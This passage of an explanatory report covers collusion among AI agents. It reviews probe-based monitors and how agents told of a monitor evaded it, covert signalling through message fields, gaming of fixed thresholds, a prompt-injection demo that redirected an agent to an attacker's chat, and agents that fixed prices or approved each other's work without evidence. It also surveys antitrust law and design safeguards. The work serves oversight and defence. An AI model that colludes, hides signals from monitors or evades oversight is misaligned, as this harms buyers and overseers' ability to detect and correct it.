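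The most damaging problem with the earlier results is that every colluder in the original tests had been secretly told to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could score well by detecting the instruction alone. When Mohsin and Rahman tested the NARCBench type of probe on telling colluders from agents that had refused, its AUROC was 0.46, no better than guessing. Another published detector, AcMAS, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

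They then trained a better probe by including refusers among its honest examples, and it separated the two groups perfectly (AUROC 1.00). But the refusers' instructions contained an extra sentence recording their refusal, which the probe could have been using. When the researchers removed the instructions and private messages and ran the same public messages through the model again, the AUROC fell to 0.61. With two other models and a code review task, it fell to between 0.75 and 0.80. Part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar kind of input. The probe also flagged 59% of the groups whose members had received the instruction but never acted on it, which is hard to explain if it was detecting a decision to collude.

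Comparisons with text monitors can mislead too. The better probe caught 86% of attempts with 1% false alarms, and no text monitor caught more than 25%, but the public discussion contained little evidence for a text monitor to find. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote. Even a detector given every agent's position in every round caught only 5%. The probe did better largely because it could detect the private instruction, and an operator who can read its agents' instructions doesn't need a probe for that.

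### What remains of the earlier results

Probes can quite reliably detect that an agent has a secret instruction to collude. This is useful when the operator didn't write the instruction, for example because an attacker put it in a document the agent read.

There is also evidence that probes can detect more than the instruction to collude. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the colluders' instruction and told them that whether to go along was their own decision. Most joined in, but 560 refused. A probe trained on these agents couldn't use the instruction to tell them apart, since all of them had it, yet it separated clear joiners from refusers with an AUROC of 0.98 in new scenarios. When the researchers tested it on the earlier colluders and refusers with the instruction removed, its AUROC was 0.73. It was weak as an alarm. Its best version caught 45% of attempts with 1% false alarms, and more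 training examples didn't help. Its worst mistakes were flagging honest agents that had coordinated in private, as agents in a well-run team might do.

In another test, the researchers trained the collusive goal into the model, so that no instruction mentioned it. The better probe, trained only on instructed agents, separated these agents from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995. But at the threshold the researchers had set earlier, it raised false alarms in 21% to 28% of the honest groups, so it needed a new threshold. The probe trained on agents' choices also ranked the agents well and raised no false alarms, but it caught only 14% of the colluding groups.

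An agent that knows about the monitor is harder to catch. When the researchers told all the agents that a monitor was reading their internal state and told colluders to evade it, the share of attempts it caught fell from 87% to 55%. Resetting the monitor's threshold recovered much of the loss. The researchers didn't test agents trained to evade the monitor.

No one has run these checks on J-PACT. Molinari and Bettineschi compared colluders only with agents that had honest instructions, so the ideas a colluding pair shares could be the contents of the secret instruction that both received.

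### Why a good score can give a poor alarm

AUROC compares one collusive run with one honest run, as if the two were equally common. In a product, collusion is probably rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 interactions are collusive, and a detector catches 90% of them while raising a false alarm in 2% of the rest. That gives

- 90 correct alarms, from the 100 collusive interactions
- 1,998 false alarms, from the 99,900 honest ones.

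Only 90 of the 2,088 alarms are correct, or about one in 23. A person who spent five minutes on each alarm would need 174 hours to check them all. Yet the detector's AUROC would be 0.94 even if it gave only a yes or no at this threshold.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more collusion. The best version of the probe trained on agents' choices caught 24% of attempts when the researchers allowed false alarms in 0.1% of honest discussions. Among the same 100,000 interactions, that would mean 24 correct alarms, about 100 false ones, and 76 missed cases, so only about one alarm in five would be correct. The estimate is also uncertain, because 0.1% of the 3,894 honest discussions is only about four false alarms.

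Checking each interaction twice can reduce false alarms. If the 90% detector raised an alarm only when an interaction looked suspicious both times, it would catch 81 cases and raise about 40 false alarms, provided its errors were independent. But such errors are rarely independent. An honest agent that looks suspicious once, perhaps because its work involves confidential negotiations, will probably look suspicious again.

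A probe's false-alarm rate can also change when the task changes. Mohsin and Rahman set a probe's threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate on committee tasks, then used the probe on code review. Its AUROC there was 0.994, but the false-alarm rate rose to 2.5%. Across 99,900 honest interactions, that increase means about 1,500 extra false alarms. An operator can correct the threshold using honest examples of the new task, which are easier to find than examples of collusion.

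### Who could run these methods

Anyone who runs the agents or the channel between them can monitor their messages. A company whose assistant deals with a shop's agent can see the messages between the two, but not the shop's instructions to its agent or any messages between that agent and other shops. Monitoring a model's written reasoning requires the raw text, which the model's developer has but its customers may not.

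Probes require the activations of every suspected agent. A team that runs open-weight models, whose internals are public, can record these activations, and so can a developer testing its own model before release. A team that accesses a closed model over the internet can't, and most product teams can't inspect another company's agents. J-PACT also requires activations from every suspected agent, and it works only among agents that share a model and a role.

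Rose and colleagues point out that providers of closed models could run probes for their customers. If a shopper's assistant and a shop's agent used the same provider, that provider would have the activations of both, but it would still need to know that the two sessions belonged to the same negotiation. Mohsin and Rahman cite an experiment in which an attack divided among several agents got past monitors that checked them one at a time, unless the defender knew which agents belonged together. If the two agents used different providers, each provider could examine only one side of the deal.

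## Who is legally responsible

AI agents can't be held legally responsible for collusion, because they aren't persons in law, own nothing and can't pay a fine. Responsibility falls on the companies and people behind them, and which of them is responsible depends on the harm. A buyer who overpaid because sellers' agents coordinated would turn to competition law. A user whose own assistant served them badly would turn to consumer or contract law.

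### Why competition law looks for an agreement

The same high price can be legal or illegal, depending on how the sellers reached it. In the three-seller example, shopkeepers who meet and agree to charge 14 have formed a cartel. If each merely notices that the others charge 14 and decides not to undercut them, usually nobody has broken the law.

The law treats shops that agree on prices differently from shops that match each other's prices without agreeing, because shops are supposed to watch their rivals. They can't match a discount they don't know about. A court that punished matching without an agreement would have to order shops to ignore prices they can see, or tell them what to charge. A ban on agreements is easier to obey, since a shop can always refuse to make one.

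In the US, Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. EU law and the UK's Competition Act 1998 cover agreements and concerted practices, in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of competing but stop short of an agreement. A concerted practice still requires some contact between the firms, directly or through someone else. Firms that only respond to each other's public prices don't meet that test, so tacit collusion often falls outside US, EU and UK law.

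### Four roles for an algorithm

The CMA sorts cases by what the algorithm does, using categories from the legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke.

Firms that agree not to compete on price are legally responsible for the agreement even if software carries it out. This is settled law, and using a language model would not change it. The two poster sellers in the CMA's 2016 case agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon. Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing And AI-Powered Evidence Avoidance* describes how they set their software to undercut every rival except one another. When the software malfunctioned, employees complained by email, which left a written record of the agreement. In the UK, the firms in such a case can be fined up to 10% of annual turnover, and the individuals involved can be disqualified as directors or even convicted of a crime.

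Rivals can also pass confidential information to a shared supplier, or hub, whose software then advises all of them. Both the supplier and its customers can be liable. In Eturas, the leading EU case, a booking platform capped the discounts that Lithuanian travel agencies could offer through it. According to Mondaq's *Europe Steps Up Antitrust Enforcement Against Algorithmic Pricing*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that agencies could be liable for a concerted practice if they knew of the cap and accepted it, even without a formal agreement. The CMA warns that a firm may break UK law if it could reasonably expect a price recommendation to draw on a competitor's confidential information, even if nobody told it. The law is fairly settled for confidential data but less so for software that uses only public prices.

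A pricing program can signal to rivals by raising a price, waiting to see whether they follow, and dropping back if they don't. It can also respond to every price cut so predictably that rivals stop cutting prices. Prompers, Ford and Plötz, in *Agentic AI*, warn that agents may learn to align prices in this way, and that the result may be tacit or unlawful coordination. A firm that designed its software to send such signals faces more legal risk than one whose software only matches the market, because its design documents may show what it wanted rivals to understand. Without such evidence, an authority would struggle to prove a concerted practice.

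In **self-learning** cases, the agents began to coordinate while trying to maximise profit, though nobody intended them to. The law is least settled for this group, which includes the language models that kept prices high in simulated markets.

Legal responsibility would depend largely on whether the agents wrote to each other. In Anthropic's pricing game, agents with a private channel agreed on price floors in plain words. If two real shops' agents did the same, there would be a record of the agreement, and the dispute would be over whether the shops had made it. A shop that lets an agent negotiate for it can hardly disown the agent's illegal deals. Prompers and colleagues conclude that companies can't escape liability just because an algorithm made the decision, and they expect regulators to focus on whether a firm could have predicted or prevented the result. The shop would reply that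 none of its staff knew of any agreement. That seems a weak defence for the company but a much better one for a director facing a criminal charge.

If the agents exchanged no messages, there may be no agreement to attribute to anyone, and a buyer who paid a cartel price could have nobody to sue.

As of early November 2026, no publicly known enforcement case involves language-model agents that colluded on their own. The CMA's March review of the subject included none, and the largest recent case, against the American company RealPage, was about a shared supplier.

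### The United States after RealPage

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024, the US Department of Justice and several states sued the company, and they later added six property managers as defendants. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) sets out two claims under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. The first is that landlords agreed to share confidential data, such as new leases and renewal offers, and to use it in setting rents. The second is that they agreed to align their prices by using the software as RealPage designed it. According to the complaint, the software included "guardrails" that overrode the normal calculation in ways that tended to push rents up.

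Under the settlement, RealPage's software may use the owner's data and public data to recommend a rent for a particular building but, with narrow exceptions, not confidential data from competing buildings. RealPage may train its pricing model on other landlords' confidential data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from a lease still in force. Any limit on how far a recommendation may move must be the same for increases and decreases, and landlords must be free to reject the recommendation. A monitor will check compliance for three years.

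A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing. The states are continuing with their own claims and told the court in September that the federal deal doesn't resolve them (Monterose, 2026, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*).

The government makes similar claims against the software's customers. In its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), the US Department of Justice accuses Willow Bridge, which manages over 240,000 homes, of sharing its own data and benefiting from its rivals' data. The proposed settlement would bar the company from using pricing software that relies on other landlords' confidential data. Renters have also brought a class action against RealPage and about 50 large landlords. Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps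 with nearly $360M to renters* that a court has approved settlements in that case.

These outcomes give companies strong reasons to keep confidential data out of shared pricing software, but they are weak precedents. The settlements ended the claims they covered without a ruling on whether the software broke the law. The federal terms also deal mainly with confidential data. A rule modelled on the RealPage settlement would have allowed what the GPT-4 agents tested by Fish and colleagues did, which was to keep prices high using only their rivals' visible prices and their own sales records.

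### California's AB 325

California now has a law specifically on shared pricing software. The California Legislature's *AB 325*, in force since 1 January 2026, makes it illegal "to use or distribute a common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke quotes the definition, which covers any method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price or commercial term. Alston & Bird (2025), also a law firm, notes that the data can be public.

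Two shops might therefore be using a common pricing algorithm if their agents run on the same language model and both feed it competitors' prices. That reading is untested. Even if it is right, the shops would break this part of the law only if their use of the model was also part of an agreement. A separate clause forbids anyone who uses or distributes such an algorithm from coercing others into adopting its recommended prices. A supplier that punished merchants for overriding its pricing agent could fall under this clause even if the merchants had made no agreement.

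AB 325 also makes it easier to start a lawsuit. In federal court, a plaintiff generally has to state facts that exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently (Morgan Lewis, 2025). This is difficult when two selling agents match each other's prices within minutes, because independent agents could do the same. In California, the plaintiff now only has to state facts that make an agreement plausible. They must still prove the agreement later, but if the case gets past the first stage, they can gain access to the companies' records, where any messages between the agents would be.

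How much else has changed is debatable. Morgan Lewis notes that the final text left out an early aim of the bill, a ban on pricing algorithms that use competitors' confidential data. According to a commentary on Mondaq, the law may not forbid anything that wasn't already illegal, because it still requires a conspiracy or coercion.

### What UK regulators said about colluding agents

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the CMA and the UK's regulators for financial services, data protection and communications. The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (31 March 2026) warns that agents can collude without being told to, and that they might develop hidden ways of communicating. Harm could come from how a network of agents interacts even if no single agent looks faulty, which would make the harm hard to trace. The paper advises businesses to be careful about letting agents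 set prices. It also states that all the evidence it cites for such collusion comes from controlled experiments or simulations.

The four regulators agree that existing law applies to AI agents and that an organisation remains responsible for complying with it, however autonomous its agents are. On this view, a company can't avoid responsibility by blaming its software. The regulators' agreement doesn't settle whether agents that reach high prices without any contact with each other have broken competition law. The paper isn't a statement of policy, so a company can't treat it as a ruling.

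### When a user's own agent served them badly

The duty not to collude protects buyers from sellers, including sellers they may never have dealt with. A user's claim about their own assistant is against the company that provides it. If three shops' agents have fixed the price of a washing machine at £400 and a shopper's assistant finds the best offer available, the shopper may have a claim against the shops but has no obvious complaint about the assistant.

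If the assistant pays £380 for a machine it could have bought for £340, competition law offers little help, because a shopper and a shop are not rivals and are supposed to make deals with each other. The DRCF points instead to the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which sets minimum standards for services and digital content and restricts unfair contract terms. The CMA can decide for itself whether a business has broken consumer law, impose fines and arrange redress.

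The shopper's chances would depend on why the assistant accepted £380. The DRCF is concerned about agents that serve the business deploying them, for instance because of an undisclosed partnership. If the provider took a hidden commission from the shop, the shopper could argue that this was an unfair commercial practice. If the assistant just accepted the price too soon, the shopper would have to show that the service fell below the required standard, which is difficult when the price was within the budget they set.

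The law of agency imposes a stricter duty. A person who buys on someone else's behalf must normally be loyal to them and may not take a secret payment from the seller. An AI assistant can't owe this duty because it isn't a person. A court would have to decide whether its provider owes it, even if the product is called an "agent". The decision may depend on the contract and on how the provider described the service.

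Users of a reviewing agent could have a stronger legal case if the provider made a specific promise. For example, a company may be misleading its customers if it advertises independent checks on every report but its agents approve each other's work without evidence. Business customers would usually have to rely on their contract, because the Consumer Rights Act protects only consumers.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which the DRCF mentions, a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's bad advice. That case involved one company and one chatbot, but the DRCF warns that when several agents are involved, consumers may not know whether to complain to the shop, the assistant's provider or someone else.

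### Is the present law enough?

Those who think existing law is enough can point out that RealPage and the landlords had to change their practices and pay renters under the Sherman Act, which dates from 1890. A ban on high prices without an agreement would also apply to sellers that had only watched the market. In Lee's simulation, prices often stayed high because the agents had stopped adjusting them, and it is hard to say what rule their owners would have broken.

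Critics reply that the law depends on an agreement, and self-learning agents can collude without one. Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing And AI-Powered Evidence Avoidance* calls this a fundamental challenge to competition law. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* adds that coordination is difficult to attribute to particular agents, which their owners can easily copy or modify. The usual ways of uncovering cartels would also work less well. The CMA offers leniency to firms that confess and up to £250,000 to people who report a cartel, but both depend on someone knowing that the cartel exists.

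Existing law seems adequate for human cartels and shared suppliers, and courts could probably extend it to agents that make written agreements. The gap is tacit collusion, which the UK can partly address through market investigations. These let the CMA remedy the effects of coordination without establishing whether the firms had an understanding. But these investigations are slow, and they change how a market works in future without compensating people for what they have already paid.

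Legislators could also regulate each seller's own conduct, for example with the audit that Hartline and colleagues propose, so that nobody would have to prove an agreement. They would have to decide whether to risk penalising merchants whose agents are merely bad at pricing, although nobody has yet shown how often language-model agents collude in real markets.

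## What a product team can do

A lawsuit usually starts after buyers have overpaid, so most of a user's protection depends on how companies build and run their agents. A product team's options for dealing with collusion depend mainly on who controls the other agents.

### Who controls the agents

In their report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much common authority the agents are under.

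| Setting | What a team can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation runs all the agents, such as a coding agent and its reviewer | Every message, tool call and instruction | Models, memory, permissions, channels, and whether the agents run at all |
| Several organisations share rules, as in a marketplace | Its own agents' records and whatever they exchange with others | Its own agents, and the common rules if the others agree |
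| No common authority, as on the open web | Its own agents' records and the messages they receive, often without knowing who sent them | Its own agents and whom they deal with |

A product can move down this table without its team deciding anything. For instance, a help desk built for human customers starts dealing with outside agents as soon as customers send agents of their own.

On the open web, a team may not know how many parties it is dealing with. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers traced the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook to only about 17,000 people. A shopper who receives three matching quotes might be dealing with one seller posing as three, which is known as a Sybil attack.

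Reid and colleagues also point out that collusion, unlike most failures of AI agents, typically benefits the company that deployed them. They therefore recommend that shared rules require every participant to monitor its agents. A marketplace that takes 10% of each sale earns £40 on a £400 washing machine and £34 on a £340 one, so it gains from higher prices, although it also wants shoppers to come back. The company behind a shopping assistant may have the best reason to look for collusion, provided it doesn't earn a commission on the price.

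Suppose a company provides an assistant that finds offers and negotiates in a marketplace where sellers run their own agents. Another agent, the checker, has to approve each purchase before payment. The company runs both the assistant and the checker, and the marketplace sets the common rules.

### List the agents that meet

Two agents meet wherever one can affect what the other knows or does, including through a shared file or a public price. The team's list might look like this:

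| Agents | Where they meet | Who could lose |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant and a seller's agent | Negotiations | The shopper, who may get a worse price |
| The assistant and the checker | Approval requests | The shopper, who relies on the check |
| Two sellers' agents | Public prices, and perhaps channels the team can't see | Everyone who buys the product |
| Two shoppers' assistants | Shared notes and product reviews | A shopper whose assistant copies a mistake or reveals a budget |

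The list may also show that the product needs fewer agents. Reid and colleagues suggest asking whether a fixed sequence of steps would do the job. An ordinary program can collect the listed prices and show the cheapest, and no seller's agent can persuade it to accept a bad deal. But shoppers would lose any discount the assistant could have negotiated.

### Write down which coordination is allowed

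An agent doesn't know a company's standards of conduct unless someone tells it. For the assistant and the checker, the rules could be:

- The assistant may discuss prices, delivery and warranties with a seller's agent.
- It may not accept a favour in return for a worse price, promise future purchases or reveal the shopper's budget.
- It must ask the shopper before it buys a different machine or gives up something the shopper asked for.
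- The checker may ask for missing evidence, but the two may not agree on a verdict in advance.
- Either agent may report that it can't follow a rule.

Alice and Bob, the agents that approved each other's work without seeing the logs, had no option like the last one. The team also has to tell the assistant how to weigh a lower price against the risk of losing the machine.

### Written rules and enforced rules

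*Institutional AI*, published in January 2026, tested how much a written rule achieves by itself. It used Lin and colleagues' market, in which two agents tend to divide two products between them. Six pairs of agents each played 15 times under each of three conditions, for 90 runs per condition. In three pairs, both agents ran on the same model (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash), and the other three pairs each combined two of these models.

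In the first condition, the agents had no rules about competition. In the second, their instructions prohibited coordinating output, dividing up the products and restricting supply. The instructions also warned that someone might be monitoring the agents, but disobeying had no consequences.

In the third condition, a program enforced the rules. It checked the public market data for four signs: sellers changing their output in the same direction at once, sellers' quantities staying unusually close together, one seller dominating a product, and a seller concentrating on one product. It measured dominance by adding up the squares of the sellers' market shares. An even split between two sellers gives 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and a sole supplier gives 1. With the costs in this market, competition would give about 0.54.

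An agent that showed these signs got a warning first. If it continued, it lost 35%, then 75%, then 100% of its profit for the round, with a minimum fine of $200, and the program could eventually suspend it from the market. Two clean rounds earned a credit towards a lower penalty. Every round, each agent read a notice with its own status, its rival's status and advice on how to recover. The program never changed an agent's decision.

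The researchers graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), according to how far the agents had divided the market compared with competing firms.

| Result | No rules | Written rules | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs graded 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs graded 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

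Enforcement lowered the average grade for all six pairs. Written rules had no consistent effect. They helped the Grok pair (from 3.20 to 2.40) but made the GPT-5 Mini pair worse (from 2.93 to 3.60).

The improvement is large, but some of it may reflect how the researchers measured it. The notices told agents to supply both products, and the grade measures whether they did. Lower profits suggest that buyers gained as well, but fines also reduced profits, and the main results don't include the prices buyers paid. The study also can't separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices, which gave the agents far more information than the written rules did. The threat of a fine wasn't enough to make agents follow the rules, since the program intervened in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines, nearly five per run.

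Written rules can sometimes help. In Zeng and Rudzicz's games, ethical warnings led most of the larger models to refuse a secret tool. But those agents only decided whether to accept a single offer. Sellers in a market see every round how much they earn by dividing the market, which may be why a prohibition becomes less effective.

*Institutional AI* gives a condition for a penalty to deter collusion. Write p for the chance that the enforcer detects it, S for the cost of the penalty and Δπ for the extra profit from colluding, all measured over the same period. Collusion doesn't pay if

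pS ≥ Δπ.

Suppose collusion earns a seller an extra £1,000 a month and the marketplace notices it one month in four. The penalty then has to cost the seller at least £4,000 to cancel the expected gain. The assistant's team can't fine anyone, but it can stop buying from a seller, and the marketplace can suspend one. The team can also make some violations by its own agents impossible, for example with a payment system that rejects any purchase over the shopper's limit.

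### Narrow the channels

If the assistant and a seller's agent can exchange free text, they can easily arrange a favour. A product team can make this harder by limiting their messages to a form with fields for the item, price, delivery date and warranty. A program can also check a form more easily than free text. Both agents still have to agree on what the fields mean, since one could read "03-07" as 3 July and the other as 7 March.

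Agents that negotiate through forms can still hide signals in the numbers they enter. Between £300 and £400 there are 10,001 possible prices in pence but only 101 in whole pounds, so accepting only whole pounds leaves fewer possible signals. If the negotiation needs free text, another model can paraphrase each message before passing it on. Reid and colleagues say this blocks many hidden signals but not all.

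The assistant should contact only sellers and services on an approved list, and treat any link from a seller's agent as information, never as an instruction. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration by Zenity Labs in which hidden instructions made an agent open a new Telegram chat and take orders from an attacker there. A product team's logs of approved channels would not have included that chat.

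None of this prevents tacit collusion between sellers. They need only the public prices, and shoppers need to see those too.

### Make the checker independent

A checker that shares the assistant's model will probably share some of its blind spots. Using a different model helps, but only partly. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models, in which two models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. The team should therefore test the checker on the assistant's actual mistakes instead of assuming that another developer's model will catch them.

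The checker should start each purchase with an empty memory, so that it can't learn from a run of good purchases that checking is unnecessary. Its score shouldn't depend on how many purchases go through, or it would have the same incentive as the assistant to complete poor ones.

The checker also needs the sellers' original quotes, because the assistant's summary could leave out the cheapest. Ideally, the checker picks the best quote before it learns which one the assistant chose, so that the assistant's choice can't influence it. If a quote is missing, the payment should be held. Training such as PROVE may make a checker more likely to insist on the evidence, but this helps only if the checker can get it.

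The team can test the arrangement by occasionally submitting a purchase it knows is bad and cancelling it before any money moves. It should test the people who supervise the agents in the same way. Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers with too many approvals begin to trust the system out of habit, and they suggest capping each reviewer's workload.

### Keep records that can be joined

To explain a bad purchase, an investigator has to follow it from the shopper's request through the negotiation to the checker's approval. If each agent keeps its own log under its own numbering, nobody can put the story together. The assistant's team could record the following for each step:

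| Field | What it lets an investigator do |
|---|---|
| Purchase number, used by every agent involved | Join the records of one purchase |
| Time, and number of the previous step | Put events in order |
| Identity of the individual agent, and the company responsible for it | Tell two copies of the same agent apart |
| Model version, instruction version and memory entries read | Rerun the step under the same conditions |
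| Full message or tool call, with the original reply | Compare the facts with the agent's account |
| Every quote received, including rejected ones | See what the shopper could have paid |
| Spending limit and permissions at that moment | Check whether the agent had authority to act |
| The agent's stated reason for its decision | Find out where a misunderstanding began |
| The checker's verdict and the evidence it saw | Spot approvals without evidence |
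| Digital signature of whoever produced the record | Detect later changes |

The signature matters most for a seller's quotes. It stops the seller from later denying a quote and the assistant from inventing one, but it doesn't prove that the quote was honest.

In a marketplace, the sellers' agents hold the other half of each record. Reid and colleagues recommend a shared log that nobody can secretly alter, with a common system for identifying agents. Such a log could do harm if sellers could read each other's entries, because they could see every private discount and respond at once. The marketplace should let each seller see only its own negotiations.

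### Test the agents together

Agents that behave well separately can still collude when they meet, so the team has to test them together. It can start with one assistant and a few sellers' agents in a closed environment, then add more agents and longer histories. If the marketplace doesn't offer a joint test with real sellers, the team has to build the sellers' agents itself. It should include some that bargain honestly, one that offers the assistant a favour, one that claims to run on the same model as the assistant, and several that match each other's prices.

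Each test should compare the price the shopper paid with the lowest price the seller would have accepted, which the team knows because it built the seller. It should also include failures, such as a late quote or a checker that doesn't answer. Reid and colleagues add a test for agents that behave better when someone is watching. The team runs the same negotiation with and without a statement that nobody is monitoring, and compares the results.

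A small test can miss a rare problem. If the assistant betrays its user in 1% of negotiations, a test of 30 negotiations has a 74% chance of showing no cases (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74). With 300 negotiations, the chance falls to about 5%. The team would need that many for each type of seller and each model, so testing quickly becomes expensive. When a test does show a suspicious pattern, changing an agent's partner or clearing its memory can help distinguish collusion from correlated behaviour.

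Model developers publish little that would spare a team this work. A developer could state how often copies of a model collude in its system card, which describes the model's tests and risks, but Anthropic didn't report this for its pricing game. Much of the detailed evidence on price fixing between recent models comes from outsiders, such as Lee and Andon Labs. Reid and colleagues note that testing whole groups of agents has no established standards, and that companies worried about their reputation rarely share failures. A team choosing a model can still ask its developer how many agents it tested together, for how long, whether they could message each other, and how often they colluded.

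### Set live indicators

After release, the team needs measurements that don't rely on what the agents say. Two such measurements would cover the main risks in the example. The thresholds below are only illustrative, and a real team should set its own using test runs and months of normal operation.

**Missed savings.** In a random tenth of purchases, the checker asks the other sellers for a new quote on the same machine and terms just before payment. If one is cheaper, the shopper gets the lower price. The missed saving is

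(agreed price − lowest new quote) / agreed price,

or zero if no quote is lower. An agreed price of £380 and a new quote of £361 give 5%. The alarm goes off when the average for one seller, over 200 sampled purchases, is at least two percentage points above the average for the others.

The threshold has to allow for chance. If the missed saving typically varies by eight points from one purchase to the next, the average over 200 purchases varies by about 8/√200, or 0.57 points. Chance alone would produce a two-point gap about twice in 10,000 comparisons. A team that compared 100 sellers every week would get roughly one false alarm a year from chance, plus alarms about sellers whose agents bargain better.

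The **price spread** indicator is meant to detect coordination between sellers. It measures how much sellers' prices for one machine vary relative to their average (the coefficient of variation). Prices of £360, £400 and £440 have a spread of 8.2%, while prices of £398, £400 and £402 have one of 0.4%. The alarm goes off if the spread stays below 1% for 14 days while the same machine becomes at least 5% cheaper outside the marketplace but less than 1% cheaper inside it. Comparing with outside prices helps rule out ordinary competition as the cause. A rise in the marketplace's fees could also set off the alarm.

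A team has to decide how much to reveal about its indicators. *Institutional AI* published its rules in full so that agents could see how to avoid a penalty. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the triggers for some automatic stops secret, because agents may otherwise learn to stay just short of them. A marketplace could publish what it prohibits and the penalties, but keep the exact thresholds secret.

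### Keep the indicators out of training

If a team trains the assistant until the alarms stop, the assistant may learn to hide what it does rather than to behave honestly. Training strengthens whatever behavior scores well, and both of these avoid the penalty.

Suppose an agent scores 6 points for an honest negotiation and 10 for a side deal, but loses 8 if a monitor flags the deal. If the agent makes the side deal in plain words, the monitor catches it and the agent scores only 2, less than for negotiating honestly. If the agent hides the deal and the monitor misses it, the agent keeps all 10 points. Honest negotiation therefore scores higher on average only if the monitor catches more than half of the hidden deals. Even if it does so at first, training will favour the kinds of deal it misses. The alarms would then stop while the side deals continued, and the team could no longer rely on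 the monitor to find them.

Reid and colleagues therefore advise keeping both the monitors' scores and the content of agents' messages out of any training reward. A team can make the same mistake without training a model. If it tries 20 versions of the assistant's instructions and keeps the one that sets off the fewest alarms, it may have picked the version under which collusion is hardest to detect. The team should reserve at least one indicator for measurement and never use it to choose between versions.

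Penalties for market outcomes, like those in *Institutional AI*, are harder to avoid than penalties for suspicious words, because a cartel has to affect the market to make money. But *Institutional AI* acknowledges that agents might still learn to game fixed thresholds.

### Respond to an alarm

OpenAI's staff traced unusual traffic to the agents' message board two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the test went on. The assistant's team should therefore decide in advance who can stop what. One named person should be on call at all times, with the authority to pause purchases without asking the sales department. The plan for the two alarms could be:

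| When | Missed savings with one seller | Narrow price spread |
|---|---|---|
| Within an hour | Preserve the records and require shoppers to confirm purchases from that seller | Preserve the price records and check for faulty data |
| Within a day | Rerun saved negotiations with a fresh memory and with another model | Check fees, stock, demand and outside prices |
| If the problem is confirmed | Stop buying from the seller, correct the assistant and calculate what each shopper lost | Report the pattern to the marketplace and show shoppers offers from elsewhere |
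| What to tell users | Within three days, the amount they overpaid and how they will get it back | That prices outside the marketplace are lower, without accusing anyone |

The steps differ because the team controls its assistant but not the sellers. The team can't make the sellers lower their prices, and it could be wrong if it accused them of running a cartel. The marketplace can look at all the sellers' records, suspend automatic price changes and contact the competition authority.

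Asking shoppers to confirm a purchase limits the damage without shutting down the service. If the team has to stop the assistant completely, it must also stop any other agents the assistant has started, and someone has to complete or cancel purchases already under way. The three days are the team's own target, and the law may require it to act sooner.

### What the controls cost

The records needed to find collusion also show what people buy, what they can afford and where they live. The team can replace names and addresses with codes, restrict who can look up the codes, and delete full conversations once the period for complaints has passed. Deleting conversations sooner protects shoppers' privacy but makes it harder to find collusion that develops slowly.

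A waiting period before payment can prevent bad deals, but it can also make shoppers miss discounts. Suppose one purchase in 200 is a bad deal that loses the shopper £40, an average loss of 20p per purchase. Delaying every purchase might prevent all of these losses, but if 2% of shoppers miss a £20 discount while they wait, the delay costs an average of 40p per purchase. If the team delays only the most unusual 5% of purchases, and these include 60% of the bad deals, the delay prevents losses of 12p and costs 2p, averaged over all purchases. Human approval involves a similar trade-off, so it makes more sense for large or irreversible purchases than for small ones such as a box of screws.

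Narrow channels also prevent useful cooperation. Assistants that can't write to each other can't combine their users' orders to get a bulk discount or warn each other about a dishonest seller. A seller's agent limited to a form with four fields can't mention that a better model arrives next week. If the team finds that shoppers are losing something valuable, it could add a field, which is safer than opening a free-text channel.

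### What Singapore asks of companies

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, covers many of these steps. It first appeared in January, and the current version dates from 20 May. FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* summarises its four parts. Companies should choose suitable tasks and limit agents' autonomy, tools and access to data; define the points at which a person has to approve an action; use technical controls, such as baseline tests and lists of approved services; and be transparent enough for users to act responsibly.

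According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the May update added recommended practices and case studies on systems with several agents, third-party agents, and people's tendency to trust automated output too readily.

For the shopping assistant, this would mean a spending limit, the shopper's approval for unusual purchases, tests before release, and a clear statement that the assistant negotiates with sellers' agents. These measures mainly protect the shopper from the assistant's own mistakes and side deals. Three sellers could each apply the same limits, approvals and tests to their pricing agents and still all charge £400, because an agent can match a public price without a forbidden tool or unusual permission.
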